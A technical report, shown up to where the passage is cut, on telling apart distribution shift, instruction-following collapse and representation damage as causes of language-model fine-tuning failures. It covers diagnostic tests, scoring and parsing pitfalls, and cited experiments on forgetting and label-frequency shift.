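# Separating distribution shift, instruction-following collapse and representation damage as explanations for fine-tuning failures

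## What are the three explanations, and what does each predict?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. The model usually gets better at something, but it often gets worse at something else, and occasionally at the task its developers wanted to improve. In one experiment in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on medical questions lowered a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 1.1%.

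The 1.1% figure alone doesn't show what went wrong. The school problems in the test may have been too different from the medical questions in the training data (distribution shift). The model may still have solved the problems but stopped putting the answer where the scoring program looks for it (instruction-following collapse). Or training may have disturbed the model's internal activations so badly that the information needed for arithmetic was lost (representation damage). Telling these apart requires some background on how a model produces an answer and how that answer is scored.

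### From training to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a special end-of-text token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Both count as free decoding as long as every token is allowed. A logit mask restricts the choice to a short list of tokens, such as the digits 1 to 5.

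The model has a few dozen layers between the input and the logits. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and computes a new list from it. These lists are the model's internal representation of the text. An angry review must produce different activations from a happy one, or the later layers could not compute a lower rating for it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make example answers more probable. It is called instruction tuning when the examples cover many kinds of request. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) says that instruction tuning teaches a model the genre of following user requests. The ability to follow instructions is thus largely a product of earlier fine-tuning, which makes it less surprising that later fine-tuning can erode it.

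Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A LoRA adapter is cheaper: the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only a correction, so that the model computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, which has 16 million entries, a correction with $r = 16$ has 128,000. Removing the adapter gives back the original model exactly. With the adapter in place, though, the activations change like those of any other fine-tuned model, so fixed weights are no guarantee against damaged representations.

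There are two main ways to score a model's answers. In the first, the model writes an answer, a parser (a small program) looks for the rating or option letter in the text, and a script compares it with the correct one. The second needs no written answer, because the script picks the possible answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The two methods can disagree badly, so an accuracy figure depends on the scoring method as well as the model. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama2-7b-Chat scored 41.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the researchers read its written answers, and 34.9% when they took the most probable first token. The two methods picked different options on 51.4% of the questions.

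### Definitions that a test can contradict

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model to read a product review and output the customer's rating as a single digit from 1 to 5. All the training reviews are about kitchen appliances, and most are positive.

Distribution shift is a difference between the fine-tuning data and the test data in the inputs, in how often each answer occurs, or in both. If it explains a failure, the same weights should do well on items that resemble the training data and worse as items become less similar. Suppose a model fine-tuned to rate reviews of products such as toasters from 1 to 5 is tested on a review of a novel that reads "I cried for the last hundred pages." The reader gave the novel a 5, but the model outputs "1" because toaster reviewers who mention crying tend to be dissatisfied. Adding book reviews to the training data should fix this error, but restricting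 the output to digits should not, because the output is already a digit.

Instruction-following collapse is the loss of the ability to do what the prompt asks, while the knowledge needed may remain. The claim here is that the right answer is still obtainable from the same weights once something outside the model enforces the form. For an enthusiastic blender review the model writes "My sister has ordered one too." A logit mask for the digits 1 to 5 should produce a 5, and so might a prefilled opening such as "Rating:". Reviews of more kinds of product should not help, because blenders were in the training data all along. (If the new examples come with clean one-digit answers they may help after all, by teaching the form again. That is a nuisance for anyone who wants to read a cause off a remedy.)

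Representation damage is a change in the activations that destroys information the task needs or leaves later layers unable to use it. If this is the cause, no rewording, mask or familiar product restores the correct answer, although the original model handles the same review correctly. The damaged model might typically output "3" for both "best kettle I have ever owned" and "caught fire on the second day". Returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the damage and training differently from there should help.

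The three explanations come, with one change, from *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026). Deng trained a LoRA adapter on each user's history and found that the adapted models predicted product ratings poorly on LaMP-3, a benchmark of real reviews. Deng's third explanation was "alignment-space corruption", the hypothesis that training the adapter pulls against the adjustments made by earlier training on human preferences. This hypothesis is about the cause of the damage and is hard to measure directly. This report replaces it with representation damage, which is broader and can be looked for in the activations.

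### One wrong answer that fits all of them

The invented outputs above are tidier than real ones. Deng's models had to return a single integer, but some returned "4/5", which a less strict parser would accept. Others wrote pieces of a review. One complete output was "An over-priced, slightly delicate, but lovely book".

Distribution shift can explain that sentence, because the test prompt differed from the training prompts and, without the familiar cues, the model continued with the kind of text it had seen most. Instruction-following collapse can also explain it. Training on a user's reviews may have made review prose more probable than any digit, even though the correct digit still ranked first among the five. Under representation damage, the activations no longer separate a request for a number from an invitation to write, or approval from disapproval, and the model can still produce only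 fluent prose. The word "lovely" is weak evidence that some judgement of the book survived, because the model could have copied it from the review in its prompt.

An experimenter can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing and observing what happens, but not by collecting more outputs of the same sort. The table gives the predictions for five such changes, assuming that the failure has a single cause.

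| Test | Distribution shift | Instruction-following collapse | Representation damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts: items and wording like the fine-tuning data | Accuracy recovers | Wrong form persists, unless the fine-tuning data taught the form | Errors persist wherever the task needs the lost information |
| Constrained output: only the digits 1 to 5 allowed | Little change; most answers were digits already | Accuracy returns close to the original model's | Valid digits, accuracy near guessing |
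| Brief recovery test: a prompt, a prefilled opening or a few training steps | Little change, unless the examples come from the new kind of data | Quick recovery, even with unrelated examples | Slow or partial recovery |
| Linear probe: a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the activations | Reads the answer about as well as in the original model, if fitted on the new items | Reads the answer about as well as in the original model | Reads it less well than in the original model |
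| Original model on the same items | Often no better than the fine-tuned one | Better, and in the right form | Better, also under the mask |

Some of the predictions in the table are less certain than they look. A probe can detect damage only if information has been lost. If the information is still present but later layers no longer use it, the probe will succeed even though the model fails. The last row also has an exception, because fine-tuning on data in which nearly everyone gives 5 stars can teach the model to answer 5 by habit. It will then do worse than the original model on a more critical set of customers, even though nothing inside it is damaged.

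The row on familiar prompts covers the wording of the instruction as well as the subject. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned models to classify social media posts about disasters, using four prompt templates for training and another to test the five best checkpoints. It reports worse performance when the test prompt differed from the training prompt, and attributes this to the model having specialised in the structure and wording it was trained on. That is distribution shift by the definition above. However, a model that had lost its general ability to follow instructions would show much the same pattern, because it could follow only instructions it had practically memorised. The mask and the recovery test are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

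Comparing with the original model takes the least effort of the five tests and is probably the most neglected. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) ran it thoroughly in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from each of two technical fields, then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same general questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, which they scored by the probability of the answer options. On BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, the share of answers that the parser could not read rose from 6% to 45%. When prompted for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words and the fine-tuned one wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

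All of these benchmarks, including MMLU, differed from the fine-tuning data, so unfamiliar inputs alone do not explain why only the written answers got worse. The pattern favours instruction-following collapse, and *SelfAug* (2025) reports a similar result, with instruction following much worse after fine-tuning and knowledge benchmarks nearly unchanged. This is not proof, because MMLU differs from the other benchmarks in subject as well as in scoring, and a model could keep its factual knowledge while losing the ability to reason through many steps. Ruling this out would require scoring the same questions both ways.

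### Why the causes mix

Two or three of the causes can act at once. Deng lists poor training examples, distribution shift and interference with instructions as possible mechanisms behind the LaMP-3 failure, and calls them "not mutually exclusive".

These failures can also occur one after the other in a single training run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. Internally, they still represented a deleted rule and its surviving synonyms as equivalent, and they lost this equivalence only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A small model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. Well before step 100, it had stopped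 writing French. Its representations of French deteriorated later, and until they did, a little French training quickly restored its ability to write the language.

When Luo and colleagues altered the training loss so that it no longer pushed down tokens that were already improbable, the representations decayed on the same schedule, which suggests that the change in output does not cause the damage inside. They attribute the decay to random noise that accumulates in the weight updates. The timing is consistent with this explanation. The number of steps before the output changes is proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each update), and the number before the representations change is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Dropping a grammar rule is not quite the same as ignoring an instruction,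 and in larger open models for writing code the researchers saw the separation only in limited cases. Still, if the pattern holds, two engineers who examine the same run at different checkpoints could reach different but correct diagnoses.

In other cases, one cause does lead to another. In training, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding ones, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier choices. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *low loss but poor text* that one poor choice can therefore move the rest of the text into an unfamiliar context. If a model should answer with a digit but starts with "This blender", its failure to follow the instruction has caused a distribution shift by the third word.

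It is often useful to estimate how much each cause contributes. Suppose the original model gets 80 of 100 ratings right and the fine-tuned model gets 50. A digit mask raises the fine-tuned model to 70 and leaves the original at 80. The form of the answer then accounts for 20 of the 30 lost points, which leaves 10 for shift or damage to explain. This split depends somewhat on the order of the tests. If the malformed answers occur mainly on unfamiliar products, switching to familiar products first would recover many of the same 20 points, and the mask would seem to matter less.

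The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. An output constraint takes little work and can be added the same afternoon. New data must be collected and labelled, and the model then needs another training run. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, including the improvements. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of correct solutions to a set of mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped obeying requirements such as writing only in lowercase. Going back to the old weights to fix this formatting problem would have lost the gain of 24 percentage points in mathematics.

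Retraining also has to differ from the original fine-tuning, or the damage will return. One option is to protect the parts of the network that matter for the older task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest on one task. Performance on the other task was between 2.05% and 84.34% better than with ordinary fine-tuning in every combination tested. The worst mistake is probably to use a mask that restricts a damaged model's output to digits, because this hides the visible symptom while the digits carry little information.

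### Faults to exclude first

Several simple technical errors are common and can produce the same symptoms in a healthy model.

| Fault | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | Ignored instructions, answers in the wrong role, text that runs on | Print the exact tokens of a training prompt and a test prompt side by side |
| Wrong tokenizer | Nonsense that looks like severe damage | Load the tokenizer saved with the checkpoint; turn the token numbers back into text |
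| Missing end-of-text token | A correct answer followed by endless text, in which the parser may find another number | Confirm that the training loss covers the final end token |
| Changed sampling settings | Errors that vary from run to run | Rerun both models with greedy decoding |
| Changed scoring script | The score moves while the outputs stay the same | Rescore the saved outputs of both models with one script |

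The chat template is the pattern of markers and separators that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, warned in *Chat Templates* (2023) that a format other than the one used in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation". Its documentation page, *Chat templates*, describes two models that share a base model but expect different markers, and warns that a program can easily insert the special tokens twice. Sebastian Raschka notes in *why prompt templates matter* that a mismatched prompt belongs to a different distribution from the fine-tuning data. A wrong template is therefore a real distribution shift, but one that the experimenter introduced by accident and can quickly remove.

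Using the official template can lower accuracy, as it did for all six models tested in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). If only the base model or only the fine-tuned model gets the template, the comparison will confuse the template's effect with that of fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model learned a new format, it is safest to run both models in both formats.

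A missing end-of-text token often results from developers reusing that token as padding to bring short examples up to a common length. The training code then excludes every copy of the token from the loss, including those that mark real endings, so the model never learns to stop.

The scoring method can affect whether fine-tuning appears to have caused a failure, even when the outputs are well formed. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how much a model's accuracy varies when the same instruction is worded differently. On a product-search task, an 8-billion-parameter model seemed more sensitive to wording after fine-tuning when its written answers were scored, but not when the more probable of the two permitted labels was taken as its answer. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and over 99.8% of the written labels were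 valid, so malformed answers cannot explain the disagreement.

Sebastian Raschka suggests a sensible order for the checks. It starts with greedy decoding, then confirms that the program loads the intended checkpoint and its own tokenizer, that generation stops at the right token, and that the template matches. Sampling comes back only once all of that works. Running the original model through the same code is worth the few extra minutes, because if it no longer reaches the score it had before fine-tuning, the fault is in the code.

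## Is the model failing because the test data differ from the training data?

Once an experimenter has ruled out the technical faults, it makes sense to check for distribution shift next, because several of the checks need no new training. This explanation is easy to accept too quickly, because test data nearly always differ from fine-tuning data in some respect, and finding a difference does not show that it caused the failure.

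### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ be the input, including the wording of the prompt, and $Y$ the correct answer. In the product review example, $X$ is the prompt with its review and $Y$ is the customer's rating.

$P(X)$ describes how often each kind of input occurs. It changes when a model fine-tuned on reviews of kitchen appliances has to predict the star ratings of reviews of novels. $P(Y)$ describes how often each answer occurs. It changes when the test reviews come from a complaints page, where 1-star ratings are much more common even if the products are the same. $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each answer given a particular input. It changes when customers of one shop write "does what it should" and give 5 stars, while customers of another write the same and give 3.

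These changes often come together, because there are two ways to write the joint probability of an input and its answer:

$$P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

Suppose 1-star ratings become more common but the reviews at each rating stay the same, so $P(X \mid Y)$ is fixed. $P(X)$ changes because angry reviews become more common. $P(Y \mid X)$ also changes, because a review that says only "Arrived on Tuesday" is now more likely to come from an unhappy customer. Which kind of shift is blamed for a lower score therefore depends on what is held fixed, and that has to be decided first.

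### Splitting a drop by reweighting

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method for dividing a drop in performance between a change in the inputs and a change in the relation. Call the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on input $x$ when the answers follow the training relation, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss when they follow the test relation. It only makes sense to compare the two on inputs that occur in both data sets. The method therefore uses a shared distribution $S$, whose density is high where both of the others are high:

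$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The increase in loss from training to test is then a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

The method can't sample from $S$ directly, so it reweights the training and test samples. A classifier is trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, each item's weight is the classifier's probability that the item came from the other set. Items that clearly belong to one set get weights close to zero.

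In an invented example, 80% of the training reviews are about kettles and 20% are about novels, and the test set reverses those shares. On held-out reviews from the training distribution, the model's error rate is 10% for kettles and 30% for novels. In the test set, the rate is still 10% for kettles but 40% for novels, because readers rate them more harshly. The overall error rate rises from 14% to 34%. The shared distribution is half kettles and half novels. Moving from the training mix to the shared mix raises the error rate from 14% to 20%, switching to the harsher ratings raises it to 25%, and moving to the test mix raises it to 34%. The changed relation between reviews and ratings accounts for 5 of the 20 points, and the changed mix accounts for the other 15.

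Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and the method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy dropped mainly because of inputs that were rare or missing in its training data. Training on more people of all ages raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented in the training data, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

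The same formula works for answer frequencies if $Y$ takes the place of $X$, so that the reweighting equalises the share of each answer.

This method is hard to apply to a fine-tuned language model for two reasons. First, the decomposition can't be estimated if the training and test sets share no inputs. This happens if, for example, every training prompt begins "Rate this review" and every test prompt begins "How many stars?", so that the classifier separates them perfectly. Second, the method compares one model on two data sets, whereas people who complain about fine-tuning are usually comparing two models on one data set.

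### What the original model rules out

The control for that second comparison is to run the original model on the same items. If the original model rates 80 of 100 reviews of novels correctly and the fine-tuned model only 50, unfamiliarity cannot by itself explain the loss, because fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on the same reviews. If the original model gets only 52 right, there is almost no drop to explain, and the sensible conclusion is that reviews of novels are hard to rate.

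This control does not rule out every role for distribution shift. For example, fine-tuning on appliances might raise accuracy on appliances from 75% to 90% and lower it on novels from 80% to 50%. The difference between the fine-tuning data and the test data would still matter, because the model performs worse after fine-tuning only where the two differ. An explanation of the failure must also show how training on appliances could change the model's ratings of novels.

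Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, offer a geometric explanation. They define spillover as the average squared change in the model's output on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\hat\theta$ the fine-tuned ones. This measures change, which may be harmless or even helpful.

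For each input, a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the output. Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely along the directions in these examples' Jacobians. To correct the initial errors on the examples, whose total size is $\lVert r_0\rVert$, the weights have to move a distance of at least about $\lVert r_0\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest effect that a step of length one can have on the outputs for those examples. The question is then whether the same step also affects other inputs. Awasthi and colleagues define the overlap $\gamma$ so that a unit step in any of the fine-tuning directions changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$ (as a root mean square). Multiplying the two quantities gives the result, with $c$ a constant:

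$$\text{Spill} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

If $\gamma$ is well above zero, some spillover is unavoidable. A penalty on large weight changes shortens the step without necessarily changing its direction.

To test this, the researchers trained small models on two artificial populations of inputs, A and B, and then fine-tuned them on 32 examples from A with altered labels. In a linear model, the average squared change in outputs on B was 0.0026 when the main directions of variation in A and B did not overlap, and 0.1555 when they were identical. In a small model with an attention layer, the figure rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Penalizing weight changes made the weights move much less, but outputs on B still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

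The researchers also moved B farther from A by spreading out its inputs, and found that spillover could grow with distance. Part of this result seems to follow from the setup, at least for the linear model, because a given change in the weights has a larger effect on larger inputs. Still, it shows that distance from the fine-tuning data doesn't prevent spillover. The theory covers squared loss, few examples and small weight changes, and its bound weakens as the number of examples grows, so the mechanism is only a plausible one for language models, where it has yet to be tested.

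### Changing the wording and keeping the content

Prompt wording is the part of the input that an experimenter can change most freely, and a crossed test takes advantage of this. Write each training item in two forms, A and B, with the same review and the same correct rating. Fine-tune one copy of the model on form A and another on form B, with the same number of steps and the same order of items. Then test both copies on both forms. The result might look like this (invented accuracies):

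| | Tested on form A | Tested on form B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on form A | 80% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on form B | 50% | 78% |

Both copies do well on their own form and badly on the other, so the mismatch is responsible. If form B were simply a confusing prompt, both copies would do badly in the right-hand column. A single number, the interaction, captures the difference:

$$I = (a_{AA}-a_{AB})-(a_{BA}-a_{BB})$$

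where $a_{AB}$ is the accuracy of the copy fine-tuned on A and tested on B. Here $I$ is 35 + 28 = 63 points. If form B cost both copies 20 points, $I$ would be zero. With only the first row, as in the CrisisSense-LLM study of disaster posts, the two cases look the same.

The best evidence on wording comes from *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), in which Lin, Sang and colleagues used part of this design. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The 3,981 training examples always called the moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts gave the moves other names, such as 1 to 4 or A to D, and the puzzles were no harder.

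The researchers also built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. A model can succeed on this version only by ignoring the instruction. The table gives the success rates for ordinary fine-tuning and for fine-tuning in which every example named the four moves with different random words.

| Model and training wording | Old words | Letters | Numbers | Random symbols | Fake version |
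|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, varied | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama, fixed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, varied | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |

The fake version shows that the models still solved the puzzles but gave the answers under the old names, so their success rate of zero on the renamed moves does not mean they had lost the skill entirely. Lin and colleagues also measured how often a model's moves came from the list in the prompt, whether or not they were good moves. This share was high early in training and then fell quickly. The models could follow the instruction at first, but they lost the habit while training on prompts in which the instruction never changed.

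This failure can be described equally well as a distribution shift in the wording or as a partial collapse of instruction following. It depended on the wording rather than the puzzles.

The results are less clear on the other task, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training. When they counted as 5 or 7 in the test, Llama's success rate fell from 71% to 0%, but it was 68% on the fake version, a pattern similar to the one in Sokoban. Qwen's rate fell from 61% to about 24%, but was only 1% on the fake version, so something other than continued use of the old card values must explain its drop. Varying the values in training still raised both models' success on the new values to between 64% and 72%.

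Training on varied wording did little for harder puzzles. On puzzles with two boxes instead of one, Qwen's success rate was 35% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33% after training with varied wording. Training on worked-out reasoning raised it to 57%. Harder puzzles and renamed moves are both unfamiliar inputs, but they needed different training data.

The design is only partly crossed, because no model was trained on numbers alone and then tested on the old words. Lin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its average score across the test conditions, which probably raises all the scores slightly. Neither limitation casts doubt on the difference between 0% and 89%.

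It is harder to say how much variety is enough. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) trained small GPT-2 models to apply text-replacement rules, keeping the total at a million examples. Models that had seen fewer than 300 different rules never managed to apply new ones, while those that had seen 1,000 or more always did. These thresholds come from small models and an artificial task, and Lin and colleagues got good results on the card game with far fewer kinds of instruction.

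### An apparent collapse caused by answer frequencies

A change in $P(Y)$ can make a model look much worse even when it distinguishes the cases as well as before. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in about 13% of cases.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The fine-tuning examples contained the model's own reasoning, but the loss was computed only on the final decision. Three training sets differed only in how often speaking was the right decision (13%, 38% or 50% of examples). The starting model, training settings and test distribution were the same for all three.

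| Model | Share of "speak" in training | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.536 | 0.637 |
| Fine-tuned | 13% | 0.455 | not measured |
| Fine-tuned | 38% | 0.372 | not measured |
| Fine-tuned | 50% | 0.357 | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) |

Macro-F1 measures the final decisions and gives both classes equal weight, even if one is rare. AUROC is based on the model's "speak" scores instead. It is the probability that a random case where the model should speak gets a higher score than a random case where it should not, so 0.5 is chance. The model trained on the 50% mixture made much worse decisions than the original model but ranked the cases about as well. It still wrote out its reasoning on about 99% of the items, as did the models trained on the other mixtures.

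Bayes' rule explains how both can be true:

$$\frac{P(\text{speak}\mid x)}{P(\text{silent}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{speak})}{P(x\mid \text{silent})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{speak})}{P(\text{silent})}$$

The last factor is 1 in the 50% mixture and about 0.15 in the test set, so a model that has learned the training frequencies overestimates the odds of "speak" by a factor of almost 7. If a moment in a conversation is twice as likely when the model should speak as when it should not, the probability of "speak" is 67% with the training frequencies but 23% with the test frequencies, so the model speaks when it should have stayed silent. Multiplying all the odds by the same factor doesn't change their order, so AUROC need not fall.

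Mendi and Bent conclude that the apparent collapse is a shift in the decision threshold, caused by the mismatch in frequencies. This seems right for part of the drop. But the model trained on the matching 13% mixture also scored 0.081 below the original, and the mismatch cannot explain that loss. The mismatch can therefore account for 0.098 of the 0.179 drop in the 50% condition, a little over half. The remainder could be some other effect of fine-tuning, or partly chance, since the paper gives no interval for it. The interval for AUROC rules out a fall to guessing but is wide enough to allow a modest loss of discrimination.

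A second model, Nemotron-3-Nano, showed a similar pattern. After training on a mixture with 52% "speak", its macro-F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.420 for the original, and it too kept writing out its reasoning.

An engineer can test whether a difference in answer frequencies caused the failure without retraining the model, by reweighting the test items so that each answer is as common as it was in the fine-tuning data. If the fine-tuned model then does at least as well as the original under the same weights, the difference in frequencies probably caused the failure, and adjusting the decision threshold may be enough to fix it.

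### What losses and distances can show

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure with a single number how far fine-tuning had moved a model from the test data. They fine-tuned a small diffusion language model for code on the Nemotron-SFT-Code dataset in two ways. Diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. One version learned only to fill in hidden tokens, and the "corrective" version also learned to repair visible tokens that had been replaced at random.

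Both fine-tuned versions got worse at MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The original model's programs passed the tests 15.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the standard version and 13.1% for the corrective one. To test whether fine-tuning had moved the models away from programs of that kind, the researchers hid 15%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in existing texts and measured how well each model restored them. They used three random patterns per text at each percentage, and the same patterns for all three models, so the comparison is paired.

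The texts were unused documents from the fine-tuning collection and the reference solutions of four code benchmarks. The table shows the original model's loss in nats per token and the change after fine-tuning.

| Source | Original | Standard version | Corrective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning collection | 1.341 | −0.243 | −0.269 |
| HumanEval | 0.771 | +0.013 | +0.037 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.838 | +0.012 | +0.045 |
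| MBPP | 0.834 | +0.011 | +0.053 |
| MBPP+ | 0.889 | +0.010 | +0.061 |

Both versions became better at restoring text like their training data and slightly worse on all four benchmarks. Every change is statistically significant, but Zhang and colleagues call the shift mild. The corrective version's loss on MBPP rose by about 6%, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 5%. They consider this a contributing factor, but too small to explain the lower pass rate on its own.

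In the reported figures, the standard version's loss on MBPP rose a fifth as much as the corrective version's, yet its pass rate fell about twice as far. Each version was trained only once, so this could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that the size of the shift predicts the size of the failure. The loss measures how well a model restores one reference solution, and an exercise usually has many correct solutions.

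Only the changes within a row are informative, because sources differ in how hard their text is to restore. The fine-tuning collection contains reasoning in ordinary English as well as code, and that reasoning is harder to restore than a short program. So the original model's loss being highest on this collection doesn't show that the collection is the least familiar source.

Perplexity, the usual measure for models that write from left to right, needs the same care. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

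$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

If perplexity on the same texts rises after fine-tuning, the model now assigns them lower probability, but it may still answer questions about them as well as before. Conversely, a model can predict the wording of a review easily and still get the rating wrong.

Embedding distance has a different weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or image. A large distance between the embeddings of two data sets is good evidence that the data sets differ but, as the spillover experiments suggest, poor evidence that the difference matters. A small distance doesn't guarantee that a model will work well on the new data either. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier trained to give old and new images similar embeddings. As intended, less of its loss came from a shift in the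 embeddings, but more came from a change in how the embeddings related to the correct labels. It was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary classifier.

Embeddings from the original model give a fixed reference for comparing the training and test data. Fine-tuning can distort embeddings, so distances measured in the fine-tuned model reflect both differences in the data and changes in the model.

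## How much of the drop comes from answers in the wrong form?

A fine-tuned model can lose points even on familiar inputs because the scoring program finds no answer in its output. *SEFE* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, calls this superficial forgetting and warns that it can hide a real loss of knowledge, because nobody can check a missing answer. It therefore makes sense to measure the form of answers before drawing conclusions about their content.

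### Strict and loose parsing

Suppose the prompt asks for a product rating as a single digit. A strict parser accepts only a lone digit from 1 to 5. A loose parser searches the whole output for something that looks like a rating. The table shows what each parser returns for some invented outputs, all for a review that gave 4 stars.

| Output | Strict parser | Loose parser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
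| 4/5 | No answer | 4 |
| I'd give it four stars. | No answer | 4, if it reads number words |
| I bought 2 of these and they work well. | No answer | 2, if it takes the first digit |
| My sister has ordered one too. | No answer | 1, if it reads number words |

A large gap between the strict and loose parse rates usually means the model still gives ratings but adds extra text to them, as Deng's models did when they returned "4/5". If both rates are low, the ratings are missing from the text.

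The last two rows show that loose parsing can find ratings that the model never gave. *My Answer is C* measures how unreliable a simple parser can be. The researchers labelled models' written answers to survey questions by hand, then tried to recover the labels automatically. String matching got 55% of them right, while a language model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled answers got 99%. The experimenter should settle the parser's rules before seeing the scores.

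The next figure to compute is the accuracy among parsable answers. If it matches the original model's accuracy, the form of the answers is most likely the main cause of the drop. The comparison has to use the same reviews for both models, because the fine-tuned model may give unparsable answers mainly to difficult reviews, and excluding those only for that model would inflate its accuracy.

### The most that repairing the form can gain

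Let $N$ be the number of test items, $c$ the number of correct answers and $f$ the number of invalid answers, which the script scores as wrong. The other $N-c-f$ answers are valid but incorrect, and repairing the form does nothing for them. In the best case all $f$ invalid answers turn out to be correct, so

$$\text{accuracy after repair} \le \frac{c+f}{N}$$

If a fine-tuned model answers 80 of 200 items correctly and gives 30 invalid answers, it scores 40%, and repairing the invalid answers can raise this to at most 55%. If the original model scored 70% on the same items, at least 15 points of the drop must have another cause. You can do this calculation without further access to the model.

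A more realistic estimate assumes that the invalid answers would be right as often as the valid ones. The model answered 80 of 170 valid items correctly, or 47%, so the score after repair would also be 47%:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c+f\cdot\frac{c}{N-f}\right)=\frac{c}{N-f}$$

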